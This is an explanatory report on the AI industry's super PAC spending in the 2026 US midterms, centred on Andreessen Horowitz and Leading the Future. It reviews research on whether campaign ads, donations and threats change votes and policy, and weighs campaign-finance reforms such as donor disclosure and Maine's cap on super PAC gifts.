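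Leading the Future presents itself as the side under attack. At its launch in August 2025, its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation (Fortune, 2025). They called their network the "counterforce." Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, posted that the firm wanted to use the network to support politicians who understood the promise of AI.

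This was an exaggeration at the time, because although state legislatures were considering over 1,000 AI bills, Public First, the main rival network, did not exist yet. By the following June, the claim that opponents spend heavily was clearly true, since Public First spent almost twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Another super PAC that supported Bores got all its money from Chris Larsen, according to Duong. Larsen co-founded Ripple, an a16z-backed company and one of Fairshake's three main donors, so even the firm's allies in crypto were divided over AI. But the opposing money came largely because of Leading the Future, which Public First's founders set out to counter.

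There is some evidence that the threat worked for a while. In the spring, advisers were reportedly telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. But every Senate Democrat voted against the crypto industry's main bill in September, when Fairshake still had tens of millions of dollars to spend, and the sponsors of the main House AI bill made it less friendly to the industry as the year went on.

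Individual members may still have kept quiet. A legislator who drops a bill out of fear has good reason to give another explanation, so public evidence will probably understate the effect.

O'Farrell also predicted that the spending would fail because voters would come to see the candidates it helped as beholden to the industry. If politicians believe this, the threat will deter them much less, since an attack paid for by AI investors could help its target. He may therefore be right both about what the money was for and that it would not work for long.

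Labor unions and gun owners' groups also promise to defeat politicians who vote against them, and most people regard that as ordinary politics. A union that attacks a member of Congress over a labor vote, however, needs voters to agree with it about labor. The ads against Bores were about deportations, so they could work even on voters who liked his AI law. A politician can answer an attack on an unpopular vote by defending the vote or voting differently, but popular support for AI rules offers little protection against an attack on another subject.

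### Access and favors

The Campaign Legal Center calls the fundraising for Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration an "open invitation for corporate bribery." It says the AI industry's early spending on the administration brought "returns" as influence over policy, and that the industry then turned to Congress.

Some of a16z's access is well documented. Andreessen helped with the presidential transition and informally advised the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, according to an excerpt from The New York Times' *Andreessen Horowitz Is Spending on Politics Like No Other*.

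The $12 million for MAGA Inc. fits the charge of buying elections better than the firm's other donations do. The money can help Trump's allies in Congress and please Trump, but it can't help reelect him, because he can't run for a third term.

Donating to MAGA Inc. looks like an unreliable way to buy policy, though. The group had raised $342 million in the cycle by the time of Claypool's study, so a16z's share was about 3.5%. The exchange Crypto.com gave $35 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Yet in June the administration made OpenAI limit the release of a new model. Large donors can get a hearing and still not get the policy they want, so the evidence that donations buy access is much better than the evidence that they buy favors.

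The firm answers that its larger rivals had access first, so "technology startups need a voice," as Horowitz put it in 2023. In the firm's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, one of its policy staff says that many policy discussions include nobody who speaks for small companies.

This is a fair description of most startups. A company with eight engineers can't afford a lobbyist, and legislators may write a rule without realizing what it would cost that company. The description is less convincing for a firm that manages over $100 billion. The second-largest donor to Leading the Future is the president of OpenAI, which the Campaign Legal Center says is worth close to $1 trillion. a16z has also invested in OpenAI, according to Duong.

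Simpler rules would help small companies whoever paid for the campaign, so Dave Karpf went too far in Tech Policy Press when he dismissed the Little Tech agenda as "just a VC wish list." Startups' need for a voice is a good reason for the firm to publish proposals for AI legislation and to send McCune's staff to talk to congressional committees. But it does little to justify ads attacking a candidate over deportations, since viewers learned nothing from them about what startups need.

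### What the ads leave out

Americans for Financial Reform documents this charge in the most detail. Its researcher Duong found that the crypto super PACs spent most of their money on messages that had "nothing to do with crypto," and that the main AI groups did much the same. In Illinois, Think Big promoted Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. for voting years earlier for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law.

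Critics also accuse Leading the Future of concealing its role in political messaging. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign against the super PAC, alleges that it funded a news site where AI programs posed as human journalists and that it paid TikTok influencers to stir up fear of China. If true, this conduct is more serious than running an ad about health insurance, because audiences would not know they were seeing political advertising.

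The law requires ordinary television ads to name their sponsor, and the groups' ads do. The sources of the money behind the ads are also largely public. Transformer's tracker lists Andreessen and Horowitz by name and links to the filings.

The record is confusing, however. Transformer attributes the $50 million for Leading the Future to the founders personally, while Claypool attributes it to the company. A voter who looks up Think Big will mainly find its parent committee.

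The QuitGPT campaign wrongly tells visitors that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC, and Palantir's connection is through its co-founder Joe Lonsdale, whose company gave $250,000. The campaign mentions Andreessen only after Brockman and Lonsdale, although a16z and its founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans and 200 times as much as Lonsdale's company.

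The two sides mostly agree on what the ads said. Bores has said the claim that his money came from work for immigration enforcement is false, but an accurate ad about a real vote on health insurance can still conceal why someone paid for it. Defenders can say every campaign talks about issues voters care about, and viewers can judge a claim without knowing the sponsor's motive. Critics think the motive matters because it helps voters predict what the candidate will do in office. An Illinois voter who chose Bean for her record on health care might have wanted to know that AI investors expected something else from her.

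### Public First, Soros and Musk

O'Farrell applies his objection to both AI networks. He wrote that he understood why Public First was supporting Bores but could not support it, because "huge political spending is toxic to our democracy." The Campaign Legal Center likewise places OpenAI and Anthropic in the same small group of donors. Shaw describes the two networks as factions in a "civil war" inside the AI industry.

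Others single out Leading the Future. *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the progressive nonprofit Demand Progress set up AI Money Watch, a tracker that follows only this network. QuitGPT says it has brought together more than 50 groups to ask politicians to reject Leading the Future, which it calls the worst of the super PACs, partly because it is the largest in AI. Super PACs can't give to candidates, so in practice a politician can only disown the ads.

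Critics can reasonably start with the bigger network. But a critic who would welcome the same money on the other side is objecting to Leading the Future's policies, and should say so instead of claiming to defend elections.

Some of the four charges also apply to Public First. It spent $15 million trying to elect one candidate, and its ads in Texas did not mention AI either. It discloses less about its donors than Leading the Future does. The charge of intimidation fits it less well because it has spent most of its money supporting candidates, although it spent $600,000 against a Republican in Colorado.

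George Soros gave nearly as much as a16z, so anyone who thinks no donor should have that much influence should object equally to both. The charge of buying favors is weaker against Soros, because the Times's August list, as reposted by RecentlyHeard, describes him and his son as funding left-leaning groups in general. Jeff Yass is more like a16z because, although his main cause is school choice, he has also tried to influence the regulation of TikTok, one of his firm's investments.

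Most of the charges apply more strongly to Musk than to a16z. As of August he had given less than the firm and its founders, but by the Times's last count before the vote he had given $445.6 million, almost four times their total. He had also run a government office, and he owns companies with a large stake in federal decisions, including the AI developer xAI. Yet his party lost both chambers of Congress, which is further evidence against the simple claim that money decides who wins.

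Critics of billionaires in general fault donors to both parties. Portside's *172 Billionaire Families Have Spent Record $1.7 Billion on 2026 Midterms* (2026) quotes the complaint that, since *Citizens United*, billionaires have "systematically bought up our democracy."

Some elected officials also want rules that would bind their own side. Claypool lists a bill to abolish super PACs by Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, who presented it as a way to stop billionaires from buying candidates. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed a constitutional amendment to overturn Citizens United, though the system he opposes may have helped him win his seat in 2024, when Fairshake attacked his rival Katie Porter. Republicans such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have fought the technology industry over state AI laws rather than campaign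 money.

Even some donors say they dislike the system. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that he "would love to see money out of politics in general," as Claypool notes, but another of his companies gave MAGA Inc. $5 million days before Trump's inauguration. The two can be consistent, because someone can want limits for everyone and still refuse to be the only one who stops giving. O'Farrell may face the same choice if he puts his own money into the fight against the AI lobby.

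## What does research say about whether such money changes votes or laws?

Political advertising changes few votes in general elections, though it changes more when voters know little about the candidates. Donors can meet senior officials more easily than other people can. Most tests of whether donations change how members of Congress vote have found no effect. Intimidation is the hardest effect to measure, because a donor whose threat works never has to spend the money. O'Farrell thinks intimidation was Leading the Future's purpose.

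Nearly all of this research covers elections before a16z became a large donor, and the best-known work on votes in Congress is older than super PACs.

### Advertising in general elections

Win rates are a poor guide to whether ads work, because donors support many candidates who would have won anyway. Field experiments avoid this problem. A campaign contacts only a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare how that group and the remaining voters vote.

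Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier studies, most of them randomized, and added nine new ones. When campaigns contacted people in the last two months before a general election, support for their candidate rose by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra vote for every 800 people contacted. The 95% confidence interval runs from -0.29 to 0.55 points, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. In the nine new studies, canvassers talked to voters at their doors, and the average effect was zero.

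The two researchers think most voters have already heard what they care to know by that stage, and that most decide by party label. Contact more than two months before the election seemed to work better, raising support by about two points when researchers measured it immediately. In the studies where researchers measured support again later, the gain had disappeared.

Most of these experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits. Only two of the 29 estimates for the last two months were about television, where super PACs spend heavily.

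In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied television ads in more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. Because they could not assign ads at random, they compared the same counties from election to election, accounting for statewide changes, and also compared neighboring counties that receive different television stations. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are both largely rural and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% of their vote in 2012, but they belong to different television markets, so their residents can see different numbers of ads.

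The table shows how much a candidate gained from 100 more airings than the opponent in the last two months. The ranges cover both methods.

| Office | Gain in vote share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| House | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

Ads matter more in less prominent races because voters start out knowing less about the candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of people could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 47% for House candidates. The ads seemed to work mainly by changing people's opinions of the candidates, with little effect on which party's supporters turned out.

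The researchers checked whether future advertising appeared to affect earlier results, which would have meant something else was behind the pattern. It generally did not. They found that ads in September and October had an effect but summer ads had none.

These results conflict with the experiments less than they seem to, because thousands of ad airings can add up even though one more contact has almost no effect. Still, moving from an unusually large advertising disadvantage in a Senate race to an unusually large advantage raised a candidate's vote share by only about one percentage point. Vavreck told The New Republic, in *Do Political Ads Even Work*, that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can still matter in a close race.

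A one-point gain in vote share narrows the gap between two candidates by two points. The three losing Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in close races trailed by 3.3 to 5.8 points, so a one-point gain would not have been enough for any of them to win.

### Why primaries may differ

In a primary, the candidates usually belong to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose. Voters also tend to know less about the candidates than in a general election, so an ad may supply much of what they know.

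The direct evidence for this is weaker than the theory. Kalla and Broockman found seven estimates from primaries, with an average effect of 4.5 points. They describe the effects as clear, but the confidence interval runs from -1.4 to 10.4 points, which includes zero. The estimates range from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 points for visits by a candidate. One of the more precise estimates, for mail, is 1.4 points. None of the seven tested television ads.

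Better evidence comes from ballot measures, which also appear without party labels. Across 23 estimates, campaign contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. This supports the idea that general election voters are so hard to persuade because of party labels.

Sides and his colleagues left primary ads out of their study. The two AI networks spent most of their money on primaries, which researchers know least about. If the ballot measure results are a guide, spending $500,000 in a primary for an open House seat could shift the vote by several points, far more than the same money would in November.

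### Dollars per vote in Manhattan and Ohio

A group's spending per vote cast gives a rough idea of how intensely it campaigned. The table shows this for the largest AI and crypto campaigns of 2026. It uses round numbers for turnout, close to those of 2022, when about 90,000 people voted in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district and about 4.1 million in Ohio's Senate race.

| | New York's 12th district, primary | Ohio Senate, general election |
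|---|---|---|
| Spending | $23.2 million by the two AI networks | $56.6 million by Fairshake |
| Assumed votes cast | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Dollars per vote cast | $232 | $14 |
| Side the money was on | $15 million for Bores, $8.2 million against | All for Husted or against Brown |
| Result | Bores lost | Husted lost |

The AI networks spent about 16 times as much per voter as Fairshake did. Even if turnout in Manhattan was twice as high as assumed, they would have spent about eight times as much. All outside groups combined spent more than $40 million on the New York race, or over $400 a vote.

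The comparison explains why a donor with a few million dollars would choose a House primary over a Senate race. It is much less useful for estimating how many ads each voter saw. A television ad in New York City also reaches millions of people outside the district, so a large part of that money was spent reaching people who could not vote for or against Bores.

The comparison also doesn't measure persuasion, because either losing candidate might have done worse without the money. In New York, the two networks' ads partly offset each other, leaving Bores with an advantage of $6.8 million, or $68 a vote, not counting spending by the candidates themselves and other outside groups.

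Estimating the effect of spending requires the cost per vote gained, not the cost per vote cast. Sides and colleagues estimate that gaining a vote costs about $200 in Senate races, $125 in races for governor and $365 in presidential races. At $200 per vote, Fairshake's $56.6 million would have gained Husted 283,000 votes, or 7% of votes cast.

That is almost certainly far too many. A gain of seven points would take a lead of over 18,000 airings in every Ohio television market, by the same study's border-county estimate, and the largest lead in any market in the researchers' data was 14,500. Their cost estimate also uses 2016 prices, and super PACs usually pay more for airtime than candidates, who are legally entitled to a station's lowest rate.

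In 2024, the industry spent $40 million to defeat Brown. By the same calculation, at $200 a vote, that would have gained Moreno 200,000 votes. About 5.7 million people voted, and Brown would have won if 2% of them, or 114,000, had switched to him. Fairshake's claim to have decided the race could therefore be true if its ads had a little over half the estimated effect. That is possible, but the estimate comes from ordinary campaigns and would have to hold fairly well at a much larger scale.

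### Getting a meeting

The best evidence that donations buy access comes from an experiment in the summer of 2013, which Kalla and Broockman describe in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). CREDO Action, a liberal political group, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical by asking for meetings with 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored it. About a dozen of the group's members in each district had agreed to attend, and all of them had donated to political campaigns.

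The group sent each office one of two nearly identical emails. It told a randomly selected third of the offices that "local campaign donors" wanted to meet, and told the rest that "local constituents" did. The donor email did not say whether the donors had given to that member of Congress.

| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
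| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors met much more senior people, but they were not clearly more likely to get a meeting, since the difference in the last row could easily be chance. If donating made no difference, a gap as large as the one for members and chiefs of staff would arise less than 1% of the time. The evidence for members alone is weaker.

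The percentages are based on few meetings. About 64 offices received the donor email, and in eight of them a member of Congress or chief of staff attended the meeting, compared with three of the other 127. The difference is statistically solid, but the numbers are much too small to support a figure as precise as "five times the access."

The experiment also doesn't show why the offices responded as they did. They may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the bill. The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether the meetings won support for the bill. Nine members cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups of offices, and Congress never voted on it.

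*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, reports a different result. The researchers sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had an advantage. The two experiments don't really conflict, because officials have a legal duty to answer records requests but can choose whom to meet, and members of Congress have little time for meetings.

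Kalla and Broockman think the effect on access is unlikely to be smaller for people who hand large checks directly to politicians, but this may be wrong for a16z. The people in the experiment were ordinary constituents who would rarely have met a chief of staff otherwise. Andreessen and Horowitz were famous investors who had already met Biden's chief of staff and commerce secretary, so donations could add less to their access. Money may affect how often they get a hearing, and from whom, more than whether they get one.

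### Votes in Congress

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why interest groups spent so little on American politics if donations could buy policy. Campaign spending that year was about $200 million, a tiny sum compared with the value of the government budgets and regulations at stake.

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) described the same puzzle three decades later. Defense companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement. One earlier estimate implied that $192,000 from the sugar industry had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If returns like that were common, every company would have reason to donate, yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates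 were at or near the legal limit.

The three researchers concluded that donations buy very little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect, or members who received more money gave the donors less support.

They also analyzed House members from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 score of how often each member voted with business. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30. When the researchers compared each member's scores across years, the effect of money disappeared. Companies probably gave to politicians who already agreed with them, which would make donations look more effective than they were.

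Ansolabehere and his colleagues conclude that most political giving resembles giving to charity. People donate because they care about politics and can afford it. The average individual gave about $115 in the 2000 election.

This explanation fits a16z badly. The firm says it gives to protect its industries, and its money goes mainly to groups that each campaign for a single industry. But the donations make sense as an investment only if the founders think the threat is large. Suppose a law would reduce the value of the $100 billion that a16z manages by 1%, or $1 billion. With the customary 20% share of profits, the firm would lose $200 million, so its $115.5 million in donations would pay off only if they made the law 58 percentage points less likely. If the law would reduce the value by 10%, making it six points less likely would be enough.

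The older studies also measured a different kind of money, PAC contributions to candidates. A PAC could give a candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle, which a member of Congress could easily replace. Fairshake spent over 5,000 times as much on the Ohio race. The studies also tested for effects on recorded votes, the last stage of the legislative process, so they would miss a donor who got a clause changed in committee or kept a bill from coming up at all. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists charitable gifts, personal connections, dark money and public advocacy as other channels that large companies use.

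### Whose preferences become law

People who think the rich control American policy often cite *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. For each one, Gilens had used surveys to estimate support among people with low, middle and high incomes, then checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial influence, while average citizens have "little or no independent influence."

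Critics first pointed out that support for policies among middle-income and high-income people is highly correlated, at 0.94, so both groups usually win or lose together. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered one critic, Peter Enns, that ordinary people often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that Gilens's claim that the affluent had an advantage on policies they strongly favored rested on 5.1% of the data. If middle-income people had done equally well on those policies, Enns calculated, only about 20 outcomes would have differed in more than two decades.

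In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Bashir disputed whether the data could support Gilens's causal claim, and Gilens and Page published a response.

To separate the groups' influence, Gilens looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. In the newest criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) shows that this step can hide real influence.

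A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave an example. Suppose politicians give rich and poor people equal weight. One policy has the support of 70% of the rich and 30% of the poor, and the other has the reverse. Average support is 50% for both, so they are equally likely to pass. Someone who studied only these two policies would find no link between poor people's support and success, and would wrongly conclude that the poor had no influence.

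Enns split the policies in Gilens's data into two sets, those that the affluent liked more than the poor did and those they liked less. Within each set, policies with more public support were more likely to become law. Combining the sets hid this pattern, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Enns also lists other research that found policy similarly responsive to different income groups, including Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?*.

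Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*, accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. Even in Enns's analysis, a policy is more likely to become law when the affluent like it more than other people do. Enns accepts this pattern but doubts that it is an advantage for the affluent, partly because it includes policies that most people, including most affluent people, oppose.

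Neither the original result nor its rebuttal is good evidence about a16z's two founders, who gave $25 million each to one super PAC. The "affluent" in these data are people at the 90th percentile, with a family income of about $155,000 in 2022. Enns gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspect that much of the influence they found belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their surveys can't test this. Enns also thinks the very rich probably have undue influence.

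### Threats that never have to be carried out

Suppose a donor warns a senator that voting against the industry will bring $10 million of attack ads. If the senator gives in, the donor spends nothing. Researchers who compare spending with votes will find a senator who supported the industry without receiving any money, and count the case as evidence that money doesn't matter. Kalla and Broockman compare this mistake to police deciding that guns play little part in robberies because robbers rarely fire them.

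*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) turned this idea into a mathematical model. In most earlier models, a group gives money to a politician who supports it, but in this one the group can also threaten to give the money to the politician's opponent. Visible donations would then be only a small part of the money that influences politicians, which would help solve Tullock's puzzle.

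An earlier version, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), describes how, in a close race, each candidate fears that the group will fund the other, so both promise to support the group and neither receives any money. They would be better off if both refused, but neither can risk refusing alone.

The model predicts that an industry group's actual donations will go mainly to candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake's support for House incumbents fits this, since 28 of the 32 were in safe seats. Its campaign against Brown in Ohio does not fit, because his race was competitive and a fully effective threat would never have to be carried out. The spending alone does not show whether Fairshake attacked him to make its threats to other politicians believable or simply to keep him out of the Senate.

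The model shows that invisible influence is possible, but it isn't evidence that a16z has any. To detect such influence, researchers would need to know what politicians would have done without the threat. They could estimate this by comparing politicians who are more and less exposed to it. If deterrence works, members of Congress facing a difficult primary should have become friendlier to the AI industry, relative to retiring members, after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Both groups would experience the same news and changes in public opinion, so a difference between them would be hard to explain in other ways.

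Politicians' private messages, or interviews with them after they leave office, could show what they feared. Reports that advisers told members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions are evidence of this kind, but they are secondhand and don't show that anyone followed the advice.

State legislatures may provide a better test in 2027, because they consider many more AI bills than Congress does. Bores was a state legislator when he ran for Congress and lost. If other state legislators who hope to run for Congress stop sponsoring AI safety bills after his defeat, while colleagues who plan to stay in state politics continue, fear of the super PACs would be a likely reason.

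## What changes to the law do critics propose, and could they be made?

The reforms that current constitutional law allows would barely have affected the $115.5 million that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave. Any reform that would have greatly reduced that sum depends on the approval of the Supreme Court, which struck down another limit on political money in June 2026.

In its September study of AI money, the Campaign Legal Center calls for more transparency about where political money comes from, stronger and better enforced rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. It thinks only the last of these would solve the problem. Other reformers want public money to match small donations, and two states have passed their own limits. The table shows how each proposal would have affected a16z's giving if it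 had applied nationally throughout the cycle.

| Proposal | Effect on the $115.5 million | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure of donors | None, though any secret gifts would be added to it | An act of Congress |
| Tighter coordination rules | Almost none | An act of Congress, or four votes at the FEC |
| Public matching of small donations | None, though candidates could better afford to answer attacks | An act of Congress |
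| A ban on political spending by companies | The founders would have had to give most of it personally | Laws that survive in court |
| A $5,000 yearly cap on gifts to a super PAC | About $111 million would have shrunk to $120,000 at most | A ruling that such caps are constitutional |
| A constitutional amendment | Depends on the limits Congress then set | Two-thirds of both chambers and 38 states |

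### Naming donors sooner, and in the ads

Disclosure bills are meant to identify donors who give through nonprofits. Under the DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2010, a group that spends more than $10,000 on elections would have to name anyone who gave it $10,000 or more. The original donor would be named even if the money passed through a second group. Some versions would also require the ad itself to list the largest donors. In its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the cross-partisan reform group Issue One asks Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before Election Day and to apply the rules for television ads to digital ones.

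The Times could count the $115.5 million only because the recipients had already reported it, so these laws would not have reduced that total. The laws might have shown whether the founders really gave $25 million to the Innovation Council, and who pays for Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a critic's press release, cites a WIRED report that the nonprofit used outside vendors to recruit "left-of-center" influencers for undisclosed ads on TikTok and Instagram.

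Faster disclosure would have mattered more in the firm's case. a16z gave Leading the Future $25 million in August 2025, and the public learned the amount five months later. If donations had the same two-day reporting deadline as large ad purchases, the public would have known in August. If Think Big's ads had listed the people who ultimately paid for them, Manhattan Democrats would have known that AI investors were funding an attack on Alex Bores over deportations.

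The main objection to disclosing donors is that people who support unpopular causes may face harassment if their names are public. The Supreme Court cited that risk in 2021 when it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. But the Court has usually upheld disclosure of money spent on elections, so a law limited to that money would probably survive a court challenge. Passing the law would be harder, because it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

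### Coordination, and what the Court did to the rules for parties

If a super PAC plans an ad with a candidate, the law treats the ad as a contribution to the candidate, which super PACs may not make. Campaigns can get around this by posting the messages they want on public web pages for super PACs to copy. Tighter rules would count this as coordination and make it harder for a campaign and a super PAC to share consultants.

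Little of a16z's money depended on such practices. Think Big needed no help from a campaign to attack Bores, and Fairshake could choose its own targets. The two networks share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, but super PACs are free to work with each other. A change in the law would be more likely to affect the gifts to MAGA Inc. and the Senate Leadership Fund, $13.75 million in all, because those groups work closely with Republican politicians.

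The Supreme Court has meanwhile loosened the rules for parties. On June 30, 2026, in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC, it struck down the limits on how much a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. The 6–3 decision overturned a 2001 precedent, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion and Justice Elena Kagan wrote the dissent, according to Lucas's *SCOTUS Clears Way for Coordination With Candidates, Parties in Fundraising* (2026).

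Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) write in *NRSC v. FEC*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, that the limit had been $65,300 for most House nominees. They expect parties to attract more donations now, but think super PACs and nonprofits will remain popular because gifts to parties are still restricted. The decision therefore gives a16z little reason to change its methods.

The Court's reasoning hurts reformers more than the result does. The FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al*, a summary of the case, explains that the majority accepts limits on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts or the appearance of it. The majority said the Court had "squarely rejected undue influence" as a reason. Most of the charges against a16z, such as frightening legislators and gaining easier access to officials, are about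 undue influence. A limit based on those charges would probably fail in court even if the evidence for them were strong.

The ruling was more favorable to disclosure. The majority treated it as one of the existing safeguards that made the party limits unnecessary, along with the caps on donations to candidates and the rule against routing money to a candidate through a party.

### An enforcer with two members

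The FEC had too few members to enforce the existing rules for most of the cycle. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation, impose a fine or issue new rules. It fell below four on May 1, 2025, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing*, almost four months before Leading the Future launched. The network therefore raised and spent all its midterm money while the FEC could not open investigations or impose fines.

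Two Republican members of the Federal Election Commission had resigned and Trump had fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left that autumn to run for Congress, leaving two Democrats. The staff kept publishing reports, so donation totals are still available. But unresolved cases rose from 190 in December 2025 to more than 300 a year later, and about a third of those were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

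One of the waiting cases concerns a network that a16z funds. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center accused two of the network's committees, Think Big and American Mission, of hiding whom they paid, according to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*. The complaint says each committee sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which had received over $10 million in total so far that year. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

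The complaint is about the committees' payments and does not accuse a16z of giving illegally. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the committees may have wanted to protect consultants who feared criticism for working against AI regulation. That is a guess about motive, and the FEC could not investigate it without a quorum.

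The rules stay in force during the delay, and the commission can enforce them later, while the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, a Senate committee approved them on party lines on December 1, and the full Senate was due to vote on December 7, with confirmation likely.

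Even then, enforcement may stay weak. A commission with four members, two Democrats and two Republicans, can act only if all four agree, so any one of them could block a case.

### More money for the other side

Public matching would help candidates compete with large donors without limiting what those donors give. The For the People Act, which the House passed in 2021 but the Senate did not, would have matched small donations of up to $200 six to one for House candidates who accepted certain conditions. A $200 donation would have been worth $1,400 to the candidate. At that rate, Bores would have needed almost 6,000 such donors to equal the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against him, and more if he reached the limit on public money.

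Public matching programs can't automatically give candidates more money to answer an attack. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona system that gave candidates extra public money when their opponents or outside groups spent more, because it penalized the other side's speech. Opponents of matching also object to making taxpayers fund candidates they dislike. Matching would probably help unknown candidates in primaries more than well-funded ones in Senate races.

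### Maine's $5,000 cap

In November 2024, 74.9% of Maine voters approved a limit on donations to super PACs. A person or organization may give a super PAC up to $5,000 a year, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. Supporters expected a lawsuit and hoped it would settle whether such limits are legal, Fortune (2024) reported. Two Maine PACs soon sued to challenge the limit.

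If the same cap had applied to federal super PACs, the firm and its two founders could together have given each PAC at most $15,000 a year. They could have given the four super PACs that received most of their money a total of $120,000 over 2025 and 2026, about a thousandth of what they gave.

The best legal argument for the cap comes from Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor whose group, Equal Citizens, is defending it in court. In *If not now, when?*, Lessig (2026) accepts the holding of Citizens United but thinks the appeals court in SpeechNow misapplied it. Independent spending is unlikely to be part of a corrupt bargain because the law bars the spender from coordinating with the candidate. But no such rule stops a super PAC's donor from dealing with the candidate. A donor could offer to give $10 million to a super PAC that supports a senator in return for the senator's vote, and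 the super PAC could then run its ads without ever speaking to the senator.

That bargain would already be a crime. The same bargain over a direct gift would be too, yet the Court lets Congress cap direct gifts as a precaution. Lessig's argument also fits the narrow definition of corruption in the June ruling. It is stronger against MAGA Inc., which serves one politician, than against Leading the Future or Fairshake, which each support dozens of candidates and attack others. A court that accepted his argument might therefore still doubt that the risk of corruption justified capping most of a16z's gifts.

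So far the courts have not accepted the argument. A federal magistrate judge permanently blocked the cap on July 15, 2025, holding that Citizens United rules it out, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*. Lessig says the judge agreed that gifts to super PACs can corrupt but felt bound by precedent. A federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026, according to Miller's *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (2026). The court had not issued a decision by early December.

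Six other federal appeals courts have struck down similar caps, so a win for Maine would split the courts. The Maine Policy Institute, a think tank that opposes the cap, thinks a split could force the Supreme Court to take the case, while a loss for Maine would probably end the case. A Supreme Court ruling for Maine might change federal elections without any new law, because the federal limit of $5,000 a year is still in the statute and only court rulings keep it from applying.

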